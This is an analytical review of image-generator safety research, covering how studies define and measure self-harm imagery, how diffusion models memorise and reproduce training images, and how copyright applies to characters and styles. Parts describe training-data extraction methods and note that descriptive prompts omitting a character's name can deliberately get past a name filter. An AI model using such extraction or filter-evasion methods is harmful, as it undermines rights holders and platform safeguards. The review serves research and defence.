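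## Self-harm imagery

A detector can recognise nudity from the picture alone, but self-harm is harder to recognise because the same picture can be a warning, a memorial or an encouragement, depending on its caption and audience. Researchers studying image models usually count suicide and self-injury as self-harm content, and often eating disorders too, but definitions vary between studies.

I2P's self-harm prompts came from searches for suicide, eating disorders and attempts at harming oneself, while drug use fell under illegal activity. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) counts drug abuse as self-harm and doesn't list eating disorders. Zhu and colleagues also group substance misuse with self-harm, but LlavaGuard groups it with weapons. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) classes self-harm as violence,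 along with torture. A picture of drug use could therefore count towards the self-harm rate in one study but not in another.

### Depiction, encouragement and instruction

A picture depicts self-harm if it shows people injuring themselves, or the resulting injuries. It encourages self-harm if it makes the act look attractive or admirable, which it can do without showing any injury, as in a glamorous portrait with a slogan praising starvation. An instructional picture shows how to self-harm, and may look as neutral as a textbook diagram. Artists, doctors and suicide-prevention charities also make pictures about self-harm, for reasons few people would object to.

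A prevention poster might show a teenager sitting alone in a dark room above a helpline number. Only the text distinguishes it from a picture of despair, so a classifier that reads text badly might miss its purpose. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that the lettering in generated images is often misspelt or distorted.

Suppose a mother asks for a memorial portrait of her son, who died by suicide. A filter on the prompt may refuse her request because it contains the word "suicide", but an image filter will probably pass the portrait because nothing in it shows how he died. If someone else later posts the same portrait with a caption that praises his death, the post encourages suicide.

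A judge that sees only a close-up of healed scars on an arm can't tell whether the scars came from self-harm or an accident. It also can't tell whether the image came from a nursing textbook or from a forum where people compare their injuries.

Some test prompts fall into this grey area. One of the harmful self-harm prompts in *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) is for a surrealist picture of suicide as a state of mind, which could describe a painting in a gallery. *Conditioned Activation Transport* makes the distinction clearer by pairing unsafe scenes with harmless ones in similar settings. In one pair, both prompts describe a figure in the same room, but the harmless version conveys only sadness.

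Giakoumoglou and colleagues sensibly asked their annotators to consider both how graphic an image was and whether it seemed intended to show or promote the harm. But their question about self-harm was whether the image "depict[s] or promote[s]" it, so a graphic image warning against self-harm and a graphic image encouraging it could get the same rating. Their guidelines distinguish documenting an incident from promoting it for hate speech, but the definitions for self-harm do not.

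### Early results on I2P

Stable Diffusion 2.0 had an unsafe rate of 40% on I2P's self-harm prompts, the same as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Filtering the training data lowered the rate on the sexual prompts, but a filter aimed at sexual images would not remove pictures of injury and despair.

Safety guidance, which had "suicide" on its list of unwanted terms, did much better. At its four strengths, it cut the self-harm rate of Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 26%, 15%, 10% and 6%. The judges' false alarms alone would produce a rate of roughly 6%.

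However, the 40% also includes images that didn't show self-harm, because Q16, one of the two classifiers, flags inappropriate content in general. A picture of a bloody monster counted as much as one of someone injuring themselves.

### What people saw in the images

Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured self-harm and violence separately. They had a language model rewrite captions of news photographs as deliberately graphic prompts in five categories of harm. They gave the prompts to five open-weight models with the external safety filters switched off. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 images, with at least four ratings per image.

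Of the images from self-harm prompts, 34.5% contained self-harm and 71.9% contained violence, so at least 37% were violent without showing self-harm. The models evidently often drew blood and injuries without making it clear that the people had hurt themselves. A judge that only sorts images into safe and unsafe would have counted all of these images towards a single, high "self-harm" rate.

The annotators found self-harm in 60% of the images from FLUX.1-dev and 58% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but in only 4% of those from AbsoluteReality, a fine-tuned version of the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, they found violence in 72% of the images from each of AbsoluteReality and FLUX.1-dev. Each figure comes from about 50 images, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 60% is far too wide to be chance. It may be another sign that newer models follow prompts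 more closely, as Friedrich and colleagues suggested for their 17 models.

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the prompts were meant to produce the worst images. They also depend on what counts as self-harm imagery. About a third of the self-harm images were "mild", meaning that their connection with self-harm required interpretation. Without them, the rate drops from 34.5% to 22.9%.

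The eight annotators agreed surprisingly well about self-harm, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.61 for hate speech. But they probably saw few hard cases, such as prevention posters or memorials, because the prompts described graphic scenes and the harmless images came from ordinary news captions. All eight also had a Greek cultural background, and a more varied group might have disagreed more.

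Automated services were much worse at detecting self-harm than the agreement between people would suggest. OpenAI's moderation service was nearly always right when it flagged an image for self-harm, but it caught only 15% of the images in which the annotators found it. Amazon's Rekognition caught 65%, but more than four in five of the images it flagged contained no self-harm according to the annotators.

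OpenAI's service still gave the self-harm images higher scores than the others in about 95% of comparisons, so its low catch rate is mostly due to the researchers' cut-off of 0.5. A provider could catch more of these images by lowering the cut-off, but would also get more false alarms. At 0.5, the service flagged only 12.7% of all the images that FLUX.1-dev generated from self-harm prompts, while the annotators found self-harm in 60% of their sample. A study that relied on this service alone would underestimate the model's rate of self-harm images by a factor of almost five.

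### Does self-harm depend on the training images?

Friedrich and colleagues varied the share of unsafe images in the training data and found no significant trend in self-harm output, while nudity and sexual content rose closely with that share (a rank correlation of 0.96 for each). As the share increased from zero to its highest level, self-harm went from 0.23% of all generated images to 0.18%, then 0.82% and 0.60%, while nudity went from 2.71% to 5.07%.

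They explain the difference by noting that a model must have learned what a naked body looks like to draw one, so the training images matter a great deal. Whether a scene conveys hate or self-harm depends more on context, which the model may get mainly from the text encoder. They therefore recommend strict data filtering for nudity and sexual content, and other safeguards for self-harm and hate.

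The explanation is plausible, but the experiment was a very weak test of it for self-harm. The rates correspond to 23, 18, 82 and 60 images out of 10,000, so the trend depends on a few dozen images. More seriously, self-harm made up only 0.2% of the 96,000 unsafe training images, or about 190 images in a collection of nearly 8 million. Removing so few could hardly have made a difference.

This changed at the higher contamination levels because the added copies came in equal numbers from each of the nine categories, which increased the rare categories proportionally far more than the common ones. The table compares the approximate shares of self-harm and nudity in each training collection, calculated from the published counts, with their shares in the output.

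| Contamination | Self-harm in training | Self-harm in output | Nudity in training | Nudity in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.23% | 0% | 2.71% |
| 1.2% | 0.002% | 0.18% | 0.34% | 4.54% |
| 5% | 0.43% | 0.82% | 0.75% | 5.06% |
| 9.6% | 0.94% | 0.60% | 1.25% | 5.07% |

Compared this way, the two categories look rather similar. Each category's output rate jumps when its images first reach a few tenths of a per cent of the training data, then levels off. Self-harm rose more in relative terms, from 18 images to 82, which is far more than random variation in image generation would explain. Hate and disasters, which were also rare in the original data, follow the same pattern, with no increase at 1.2% contamination and a clear increase at 5%. Weapons, the most common category, had already stopped rising at 1.2%.

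The correlation also includes a smaller collection of 1 million images with 9.6% contamination but no added copies. Self-harm made up only about 0.02% of that collection. Total contamination is therefore a poor measure of how much self-harm a model saw during training, and the lack of a correlation with total contamination is little evidence about whether self-harm images in the training data affect a model's output.

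None of this proves that they do. Each row of the table comes from a single trained model, and the copies were all of the same 190 or so pictures, each repeated about 180 times at 5% contamination. A more varied set of images might have had a different effect. The model with no flagged images in its training data still produced 23 self-harm pictures, so context or the text encoder must play some part, unless the filter missed relevant images. But Friedrich and colleagues give a wound as an example of something a model has to learn from pictures, and many self-harm images show wounds.

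Another problem is that LlavaGuard puts each unsafe image in a single category, so it may label a bloody self-harm picture as violence. Late in its training, the model with zero contamination produced 609 unsafe images from a sample of 4,000 prompts, and 68 of these came from self-harm prompts. At a rate of 0.23%, only about nine images in the whole sample would carry the self-harm label, so LlavaGuard must have put most of the 68 in other categories. The human ratings were similar, with self-harm prompts leading to violence twice as often as to recognisable self-harm.

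A developer who read the original result as a reason not to filter self-harm images would be taking a risk. A fairer test would give the model equally large and varied sets of nude and self-harm images, and have people label the output.

### Pictures that are harmful only in context

Removing graphic pictures would still leave pictures that encourage self-harm or give instructions for it without showing any injury. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicine, drawn in a style that might appeal to children.

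They wrote 669 requests for such images in ten areas, one of which combines self-harm with substance misuse, and sent them to 11 recent image generators, including GPT Image 2 and several versions of Google's Nano Banana. On average, the generators refused 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.4%. These figures cover all ten areas, so the rate for self-harm alone could be quite different. They also come from a test set designed to find harm, not from the requests people normally send.

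Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 14.6% of the harmful images when given only the picture and 43.0% when also given the prompt. It flagged none of the 200 harmless images in either case. A company that hosts a generator can give the classifier the prompt, but a social network where someone later posts the picture usually doesn't have it. Even with the prompt, the company can't tell what the picture will be used for, such as whether a picture of scars is for a nursing course.

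Zhu and colleagues also had a general-purpose model judge separately whether the picture contained relevant content, whether this was seriously harmful, whether the picture's design supported the harm, and whether anything in it made the content harmless. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, this raised the share of harmful images caught from 62.6% to 90.8%. There were again no false alarms among the 200 harmless images, but with so few, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The last question matters most for self-harm, because it prompts the judge to look for a helpline number or a medical label before blocking a picture.

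Neither study measured how generated self-harm pictures affect the people who see them. Giakoumoglou and colleagues' annotators only estimated distress, giving the highest rating to images "very likely to cause distress". The researchers noted in their guidelines that people with experience of self-harm may be especially affected. Zhu and colleagues had five people compare 100 generated images with text versions of the same content. On average, they rated the images as more useful for the harmful purpose, across all five purposes studied. The raters judged how useful a picture looked, so the result can't show whether anyone would act on it.

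## Memorised training images

An image that looks harmless can still be a near-copy of a training image, such as a shop's photograph of a beige carpet. Most of the evidence on such copies comes from the first Stable Diffusion and closely related models. The first Stable Diffusion's developers left duplicate images in its training data, although removing duplicates is the main safeguard against copying.

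### When a picture counts as a copy

A generated image rarely matches a training image pixel for pixel, so researchers have to decide how similar the two must be to count as memorisation. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) defines memorisation using three quantities, $(k,\ell,\delta)$.

The symbol $\ell$ stands for a measure of the distance between two images. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used

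$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of the two images at the same position, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the number of values in each image. Identical images have a distance of 0, and an all-black and an all-white image have a distance of 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file changes it by about 0.02 on average.

The threshold $\delta$ is the largest distance at which two images count as the same. Nasr and colleagues set it at 0.15 for copies from Stable Diffusion. A training image is extractable if a practical method can get the model to produce a picture within $\delta$ of it. The method may not use the training image itself as input, since it could then just return it.

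An image is memorised in the $(k,\ell,\delta)$ sense if it is extractable and at most $k$ training images lie within $\delta$ of it, so $k$ limits the number of near-duplicates. With $k=1$, the model has learned the image from a single example, which is alarming if the image is a private photo. With $k=1{,}000$, the image may be a film poster that appears widely on the web.

When the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognisable picture of him. The picture doesn't count as memorised, because even the closest training images were more than 0.3 away, twice the maximum distance for a match. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a new picture of a recognisable person can still harm that person's privacy.

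Measuring distance pixel by pixel can also produce false matches. In a test on small images, nearly all the "copies" within a distance of 0.05 were plain blue skies or green landscapes. The researchers therefore counted a small image as a copy only if it was much closer to one training image than to other similar ones.

The test makes the opposite error, missing a copy, when a model reproduces most of an image and changes the rest. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found many such cases among product photographs, where the same furnished room appeared with carpets of different colours. Suppose the carpet fills a quarter of the picture, its pixel values change by 0.4, and everything else stays identical. The distance is √(0.25 × 0.4²) = 0.2, which is above the 0.15 threshold, so the test does not count the picture as a copy.

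Webster called these pictures "template verbatims". Later researchers distinguish template memorisation from verbatim memorisation, the near pixel-perfect reproduction of a whole image. To detect a template copy, Webster searched the training data for similar images, masked the part that varied and compared the rest.

Many studies now use SSCD, a neural network trained to recognise copied images, even altered ones. It converts each image into an embedding and scores two images by how similar their embeddings are, with identical images scoring 1. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) treats a score above 0.5 as memorisation and describes this as the most rigorous threshold in earlier work. A study with a higher threshold would find fewer copies among the same images.

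### The extraction studies of 2022 and 2023

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 9,000 captions chosen at random from its training data. They generated a picture from each caption and searched 12 million training images for the closest match. About 170 pictures, or 1.9%, had a match that scored above 0.5 on SSCD, a copy-detection model. Some repeated only a background or an object. None matched the image its caption came from, so the copied content came from other training images.

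The 1.9% could be too low, because the 12 million images were less than 0.6% of the training data. It could also be too high for ordinary use, because captions from the training data may lead the model to reproduce training images more often than prompts people write themselves. The researchers saw a lot of copying among pictures that scored above the 0.5 threshold, but they didn't claim that all of them were copies.

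Nasr and colleagues looked for near pixel-perfect copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. From the 160 million images in their version of the training set, they picked the 350,000 with the most near-duplicates, because they expected to find copies of those. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, using different seeds, for a total of 175 million.

Different seeds normally give different pictures, but a memorised image comes out almost the same every time. The researchers therefore flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another, then compared the flagged pictures with the training images. The paper says they found 94 copies within the distance of 0.15 and 13 more by eye, which makes 107, but it reports a total of 109. Photographs of recognisable people made up 58% of the copies.

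That is about one copy per 3,200 captions, or 0.03%. The share of generated pictures that were copies may be much lower, because a caption needed only 10 matching pictures out of 500 to count. Roughly 1,100 to 54,500 of the 175 million pictures were copies, or between one in 160,000 and one in 3,200, depending on how often each caption repeated its image.

These figures don't measure the chance that an ordinary user, who might type a new prompt and make four pictures, will get a copy. The researchers tested only the most duplicated 0.2% of the training images and generated 500 pictures from each image's original caption. Most of the images they extracted appeared at least 100 times in the training data. The count also leaves out most template copies and any image that appeared in fewer than 10 of the 500 pictures, so it doesn't cover everything the model had memorised.

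The same team tried the captions of the 10,000 training images least like any others and found no copies. This suggests that duplication matters, but the evidence is limited. Even at the rate for heavily duplicated images, 10,000 captions would yield only about three copies, so the test could easily have found none if the rate were only slightly lower.

Imagen, a larger Google model that the public couldn't download, did worse on this test. It reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual training images, each of which appeared only once in the data. Nasr and colleagues also extracted 23 of Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated images. They call this 2.3% rate significantly higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the Stable Diffusion rate covers its 350,000 most duplicated images. If 23 of the 109 copies extracted from Stable Diffusion came from its own top 1,000, the two models' rates for their top 1,000 images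 would be the same.

Webster searched the captions of 2 million heavily duplicated images with far less computing. Memorised images are often recognisable after a single denoising step, when other images are still blurred, so one step was enough to shortlist likely captions. This requires some control over the generation process, but not always access to the model's weights. Webster then tested several other models with prompts that had produced copies.

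| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Copies of the captioned image | Copies of another training image | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

The rows are not rates and don't allow a fair ranking. Webster tested Midjourney by hand on only about 100 prompts, and chose the prompts for both Midjourney and DeepFloyd IF because they had scored highly on Stable Diffusion 1. Images that only the newer models had memorised would not show up. (Webster's text also says that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, although the table lists four.)

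Users made OpenJourney and Realistic Vision by training Stable Diffusion 1 further, and both models still reproduced the original model's training images. Realistic Vision produced more exact copies than the original. A fine-tuned model can therefore output copies of images that the people who fine-tuned it never used.

### Duplicates and captions

Duplication increases memorisation because a model that trains on an image 1,000 times has many more chances to fit it exactly. According to Webster, about 500 million files in LAION's English collection, part of Stable Diffusion's training data, were exact duplicates. In a study by Somepalli and colleagues, the training images that most closely matched generated ones had 34 copies each on average, compared with about 12 for a random training image.

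Duplicating an image in the training data is not enough to make a model reproduce it, since Nasr and colleagues got only 109 copies from 350,000 heavily duplicated images. Models can also reproduce images that aren't duplicated. Somepalli and colleagues trained small models on 300 and 3,000 photographs of celebrities, and both models reproduced some of the photographs. A model trained on the full collection produced similar faces, but the researchers found no exact copies among those they inspected.

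A model trained on only 300 photographs trains on each one many times, even if there are no duplicates. Somepalli and colleagues point out that copying every image in a dataset 1,000 times should change nothing if the amount of training stays the same. An image is at risk of being memorised when the model trains on it much more often than on the rest, or when there are too few other images to learn from.

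A training image's caption affects whether a prompt can reproduce the image. Webster found that duplicates of memorised images shared the same caption more often than duplicates of other images. This makes sense because the network is trained to predict noise. If a caption always accompanies the same picture, the network can predict the noise very accurately by assuming that picture whenever it receives the caption, which it can't do when a caption goes with many different pictures.

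Kim and No cite a 2023 follow-up by Somepalli's team as evidence that very specific captions are a major cause of memorisation. Sometimes part of a caption is enough to reproduce memorised content. In the 2022 study, a phrase common in wall art advertisements produced the same sofa in about 20% of pictures, whatever artwork the rest of the prompt described.

### What happens during denoising

Guidance makes a memorised image appear sooner. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, analysed this mathematically for latent diffusion models. At the first step the grid contains only noise, so without a prompt the denoiser's best guess at the final latent is close to the average of all the training latents, $\mu$. With the caption of a memorised image, its best guess can already be that image's latent, $x^*$. Classifier-free guidance with scale $s$ then produces an estimate close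 to

$$\mu+s\,(x^*-\mu)$$

For example, if one number in the latent is 0.1 in the average and 0.3 in the memorised image, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives an estimate of 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.6. The software moves the latent only part of the way towards this exaggerated estimate, but it still makes a much bigger move towards the memorised image than it would without guidance.

At the next step, the grid already contains traces of the memorised image. The prediction without the prompt uses the same grid, so it can start to move towards that image too. If both predictions are close enough to the memorised image at the last step, the finished picture is a copy. The proof applies when the training loss for that image and caption is low enough. It also assumes that the network makes the best possible predictions, which real networks only approximate.

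Experiments fit this account. *Steering Away from Memorization* (Karnik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two steps of guidance were enough to reproduce a memorised image, even though the software switched guidance off for the remaining steps. They describe a "basin of attraction", a region that becomes harder to leave as denoising proceeds. They also found that, on three versions of Stable Diffusion, the predictions with and without the prompt differ more for memorised prompts than for others. Developers can use this difference as a warning sign before the image is finished.

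### The role of the text embedding

Kim and No attribute memorisation to the way Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP text encoder handles short prompts. The encoder always outputs embeddings for 77 tokens, and the software pads shorter prompts by repeating the end-of-text marker. CLIP's training directly optimises only this marker's embedding, which has to represent the whole caption. The denoiser therefore receives dozens of near-identical summaries of a short prompt. All the memorised prompts from earlier studies had fewer than 40 tokens, so each produced more than 30 of these summaries.

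To test the idea, Kim and No blanked out different parts of the text embedding for 458 memorised prompts and used SSCD to measure how similar the new pictures were to the originals. The pictures stayed fairly similar when the embeddings of the words were blanked, with an average score of 0.42, but the score fell to 0.07 when the padding was blanked. The words still matter because the encoder carries their meaning into the end marker and the padding, from which the denoiser seems to get most of it.

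These results are good evidence about how Stable Diffusion 1.4 retrieves a memorised image. Kim and No go further and argue that Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes hardly any exact copies because its new text encoder uses neutral padding, not mainly because its developers removed duplicates. Both changes came with the second generation of Stable Diffusion, so comparing the old and new models can't separate their effects. That would require training the same model with only one of the changes.

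Padding can't be a general explanation, because models trained without any text also copy training images. Nasr and colleagues trained such models on CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 tiny pictures, then generated about a million images and found copies of 1,280 training pictures, about 2.5% of the collection.

The mechanism may also differ between verbatim and template memorisation. In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) measured how much cross-attention the denoiser gives to each token. The end marker received far more attention for verbatim copies than for ordinary prompts. This was not the case for template copies, though several other tokens stood out.

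However, the comparison of the end marker used verbatim copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and template copies from Stable Diffusion 2.0. The two models have different text encoders and handle padding differently, so the contrast may come from the models rather than the type of memorisation. Measuring both types on the same model would help settle this.

### Newer models

Removing duplicates from the training data seems to have made verbatim copies rarer. Webster's counts for Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF support this, although the change of text encoder may explain part of the decrease. Both models still produced template copies.

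Much less is known about current models. Kim and No write that researchers have not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorisation. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but no comparable public set seems to exist for newer models. Even the 500-prompt list needs care, because Kim and No found that some of its prompts reproduce an image only with particular seeds and that only 86 produce matching verbatim copies. They had to add 372 prompts from another collection to reach their total of 458.

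Making a new list of memorised images is difficult because, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, earlier extraction methods relied on extra information such as captions or access to the training images. If the training data are private, a tester may notice that a prompt keeps producing the same picture but can't confirm what it copies.

The rate of copying in current models is therefore unknown. It may have fallen, because developers now know that they should remove duplicates from their training data. But in Nasr and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, models that produced better images also tended to memorise more, and the researchers warned that the problem could grow as models improve.

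Users can also add memorised images to a model that had none. Many people customise image generators with LoRAs, small sets of extra weights trained on a few pictures and shared online. Someone who downloads a LoRA usually can't check which pictures it was trained on. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, trained LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pokémon pictures and celebrity portraits. Without any safeguard, the average SSCD scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, well above the 0.5 threshold. These results don't measure how much the original models had memorised.

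### Removing duplicates before training

Deduplicating the training data is the most direct safeguard, and users cannot switch it off, but it only reduces copying. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained a new model, the number of copied images fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger effect on web-scale collections, where extraction depended much more on duplication.

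In Yu and colleagues' tests, deduplication cut the average SSCD score of the celebrity LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.93 to 0.53. The score for the Pokémon LoRA fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. Image quality barely changed in either case.

Most of the effort of removing duplicates comes before training. Comparing every pair of images pixel by pixel is impractical in a collection of hundreds of millions, so developers compare compact embeddings or fingerprints instead. These methods can miss template images, such as a thousand photographs of the same room with different carpets. The photographs are not duplicates in the usual sense, but the model learns to reproduce the room from them.

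A looser definition of a duplicate would catch more of these photographs, but it might also remove pictures that only happen to look alike. That risk may be acceptable, since Webster cites work on LAION-400M in which researchers removed about half of the images as near-duplicates in meaning without making CLIP worse. An image generator might not do as well on the smaller collection, however.

Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee in theory. It limits how much any single image can change the model by capping its effect on each training step and adding noise. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, training failed every time, even with weak privacy settings. Yu and colleagues got it to work for LoRAs, but the pictures became less attractive and the average SSCD scores stayed at 0.60 or above.

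### Weakening the prompt during generation

Other safeguards change how the model uses the prompt without changing the trained model itself. One early method inserts random words to try to break the link between a caption and its image, but this often isn't enough to prevent copying. In Kim and No's comparison, the resulting images still had an average similarity of 0.58 to the original memorised output. Replacing the repeated end markers with neutral padding reduced the similarity to 0.14, and blanking the remaining end marker as well reduced it to 0.08.

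The same change hardly affected pictures from ordinary prompts. A standard measure of how well pictures match their prompts fell from 0.35 to 0.34, and the aesthetic score fell from 5.47 to 5.42. A provider could therefore apply the method to every prompt without first detecting which ones are memorised. But Kim and No tested it only on verbatim copies from a model with this padding. They also found that blanking all the padding often ruined the picture, while blanking 70% of it usually didn't.

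Joo and colleagues compared several methods at different strengths and found that stronger settings moved pictures further from the training images but also made them follow the prompt less well. For a prompt that described a performance, two methods avoided the original photograph by leaving out part of what the user had asked for. One produced a plain portrait of the performer, and the other showed two people posing together.

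Joo and colleagues' method spreads attention more evenly across the prompt and then strengthens the words. At the same average similarity to the training images (0.23), it scored 0.273 for matching the prompt, slightly better than the 0.265 scored by a method that adjusts the starting noise. Increasing the protection still sacrifices some quality.

A method that works on verbatim copies can fail on template copies. Zhao and colleagues tested a technique that suppresses attention to the prompt's end marker and padding. It worked well on verbatim copies, but on template copies from Stable Diffusion 2.0 it did no better than older methods and sometimes did worse. Their alternative looks for unusual peaks of attention in each prompt, so it doesn't assume that the end marker causes the copying.

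Anyone who runs an open-weight model can omit these methods, all of which leave the memorised image in the weights. Developers can also try to prune the weights responsible, though it is disputed whether this removes the image or only makes it harder to retrieve.

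## Copyrighted images, characters and styles

Memorisation, copyright and infringement are distinct. A model has memorised an image if it can closely reproduce it. An image is copyrighted if the law gives someone the exclusive right to copy it. A person infringes copyright by copying a protected work, or doing something else the law reserves for the owner, without permission or a legal exception. A model can memorise an image that is not copyrighted, and a generated picture can infringe copyright without matching any training image.

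### Where the three properties come apart

| Output | Memorised? | Copyrighted? | Infringing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near-copy of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* | Yes | No | No |
| Elsa from *Frozen* in a pose found in no training image | No | Yes, the character | Quite possibly |
| A new harbour scene in a living painter's style | No | The style is not | Usually not |
| A new picture with a stock agency's watermark | Only the watermark | Not the main issue | Possibly of a trade mark |
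| A near-copy of a stock photo, made under a licence that allows it | Yes | Yes | No |

Van Gogh died in 1890, so *The Starry Night* is out of copyright and anyone may copy it. In the EU, a faithful photograph of such a painting isn't copyrighted either. A study of memorisation would still be right to count a model's near-copy of the painting, because it shows that the model can reproduce a training image.

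By contrast, a copy detector would find no match for the drawing of Elsa among the training images, but a court might still decide that the drawing copies the features that make the character recognisable.

European courts usually apply two tests for infringement, according to *AI And Copyright* (2026), the law firm Hannes Snellman's summary of a pending EU case about news articles. Someone must have copied the protected work to create the new one, and people must still be able to recognise protected elements in the result. A coincidental likeness fails the first test. A picture that draws on a photograph but keeps only its subject, such as a lighthouse at dusk, fails the second, because copyright protects how the photographer showed the lighthouse, not the idea of photographing one.

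### Characters that nobody named

Copyright can protect a character beyond the drawings or film frames in which it first appeared. The US appeals court that covers California set out a test for this in *DC Comics v. Towle*, a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile. To qualify, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, and be especially distinctive. Elsa would easily pass this test, unlike a generic ice queen.

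Users can get images of protected characters without naming them. Luxi He, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this with 50 popular characters from different studios and countries in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*. They prompted image and video models both with the characters' names and with descriptions or keywords that left the names out. They used GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to judge whether each result showed the character. They also measured whether the result contained what the user had asked for, since a model could avoid every protected character by producing images that don't match the request.

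The models often produced the characters from prompts that didn't name them. Sometimes two generic keywords were enough, and one pair consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. Keywords that often appear alongside a character's name in LAION's captions worked particularly well, which suggests that the models learned the association from their training data.

A prompt that produces a copyrighted character by accident can also be used deliberately to get past a filter, as with the unrequested nudity in early versions of Stable Diffusion. Someone who asks for an original plumber for a children's game may get Mario, and someone who wants Mario can use the same prompt if the filter blocks the name "Mario".

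The study doesn't show how often ordinary users get protected characters. All 50 characters were famous, and the models had probably trained on many pictures of each.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rate for newer models could be higher or lower. Newer models tend to follow prompts more closely, so they may draw a named character more accurately but rely less on familiar characters when a prompt is vague.

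### Imitated styles

Copyright protects particular works, not an artist's general style. If a model produces a new harbour scene with a living painter's loose brushwork and muted colours, the painter usually has no copyright claim over the picture itself. The painter may have a separate complaint against the developer for copying the paintings to train the model.

Naming an artist to request their style may also lead the model to reproduce a famous composition or a recurring character, and copyright may protect both. In March 2025, many ChatGPT users turned their photos into scenes resembling films by the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The studio would find it difficult to claim copyright in the soft colours and rounded faces alone, but it would have a stronger claim over a picture that added Totoro, its best-known creature.

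OpenAI said at the time that it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles. A company can adopt such a rule even though copyright law doesn't require it. If a picture in a blocked artist's style gets through, it is a concept leak under the company's policy but may be lawful.

### The argument that a model contains its training images

All these examples concern finished pictures. Some copyright owners also claim that the trained model is itself a copy of the images it learned from. If they are right, a company might infringe by distributing the weights, even if nobody ever generated a copy. The argument runs as follows:

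1. A file can be a copy of a picture without looking like one, as long as a machine can recover the picture from it.
2. People have recovered close copies of some training images from diffusion models without giving the models those images.
3. The detail in those pictures came from the model's weights, and not from the prompt or the random noise.
4. The weights therefore contain copies of those images.

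Few people would dispute the first premise, since a JPEG file is a list of numbers and can still be a copy of a photograph. The definition of a copy in US law includes works that people can perceive only with the help of a machine. The extraction studies described in the previous section support the second premise, at least for older models.

The third premise is needed because a model can produce a picture without containing it. A drawing program can produce any picture if the user supplies every line, but it doesn't contain all those pictures.

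A caption carries too little information to supply the detail in a memorised photograph. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, so each token conveys at most log₂(49,408), or about 15.6 bits. A caption of 40 tokens therefore conveys at most 624 bits, or 78 bytes, whereas a 512 by 512 pixel photograph saved as a medium-quality JPEG takes up tens of thousands of bytes. The starting noise can't supply the detail either, because different seeds produce almost the same picture, so the detail must come from the model's weights.

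In *The Files are in the Computer*, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann (2024) make the fullest legal case that a model is a copy, under US copyright law, of any work it has memorised. They count a work as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They distinguish memorisation from extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to produce the copy, and from regurgitation, in which the model produces it whatever the user intended. On their account, extraction and regurgitation reveal something that was already in the model.

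Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model can both learn patterns and store pictures, contrary to the usual objection that it only learns patterns. If the patterns are specific enough to reproduce a particular photograph, they serve the same function as a file for copyright purposes.

Another objection is that the weights are far too small to store the training images. An expert in the Getty case, discussed below, pointed out that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4 fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file. That file has room for about 1.5 bytes for each of the roughly 2.3 billion images in the English part of LAION-5B.

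The model file is too small to contain all the training images in any form close to the originals, but it could contain some. Researchers extracted 109 images from Stable Diffusion in 2023. At 40,000 bytes each, these would take up about 4.4 megabytes, or 0.13% of the file.

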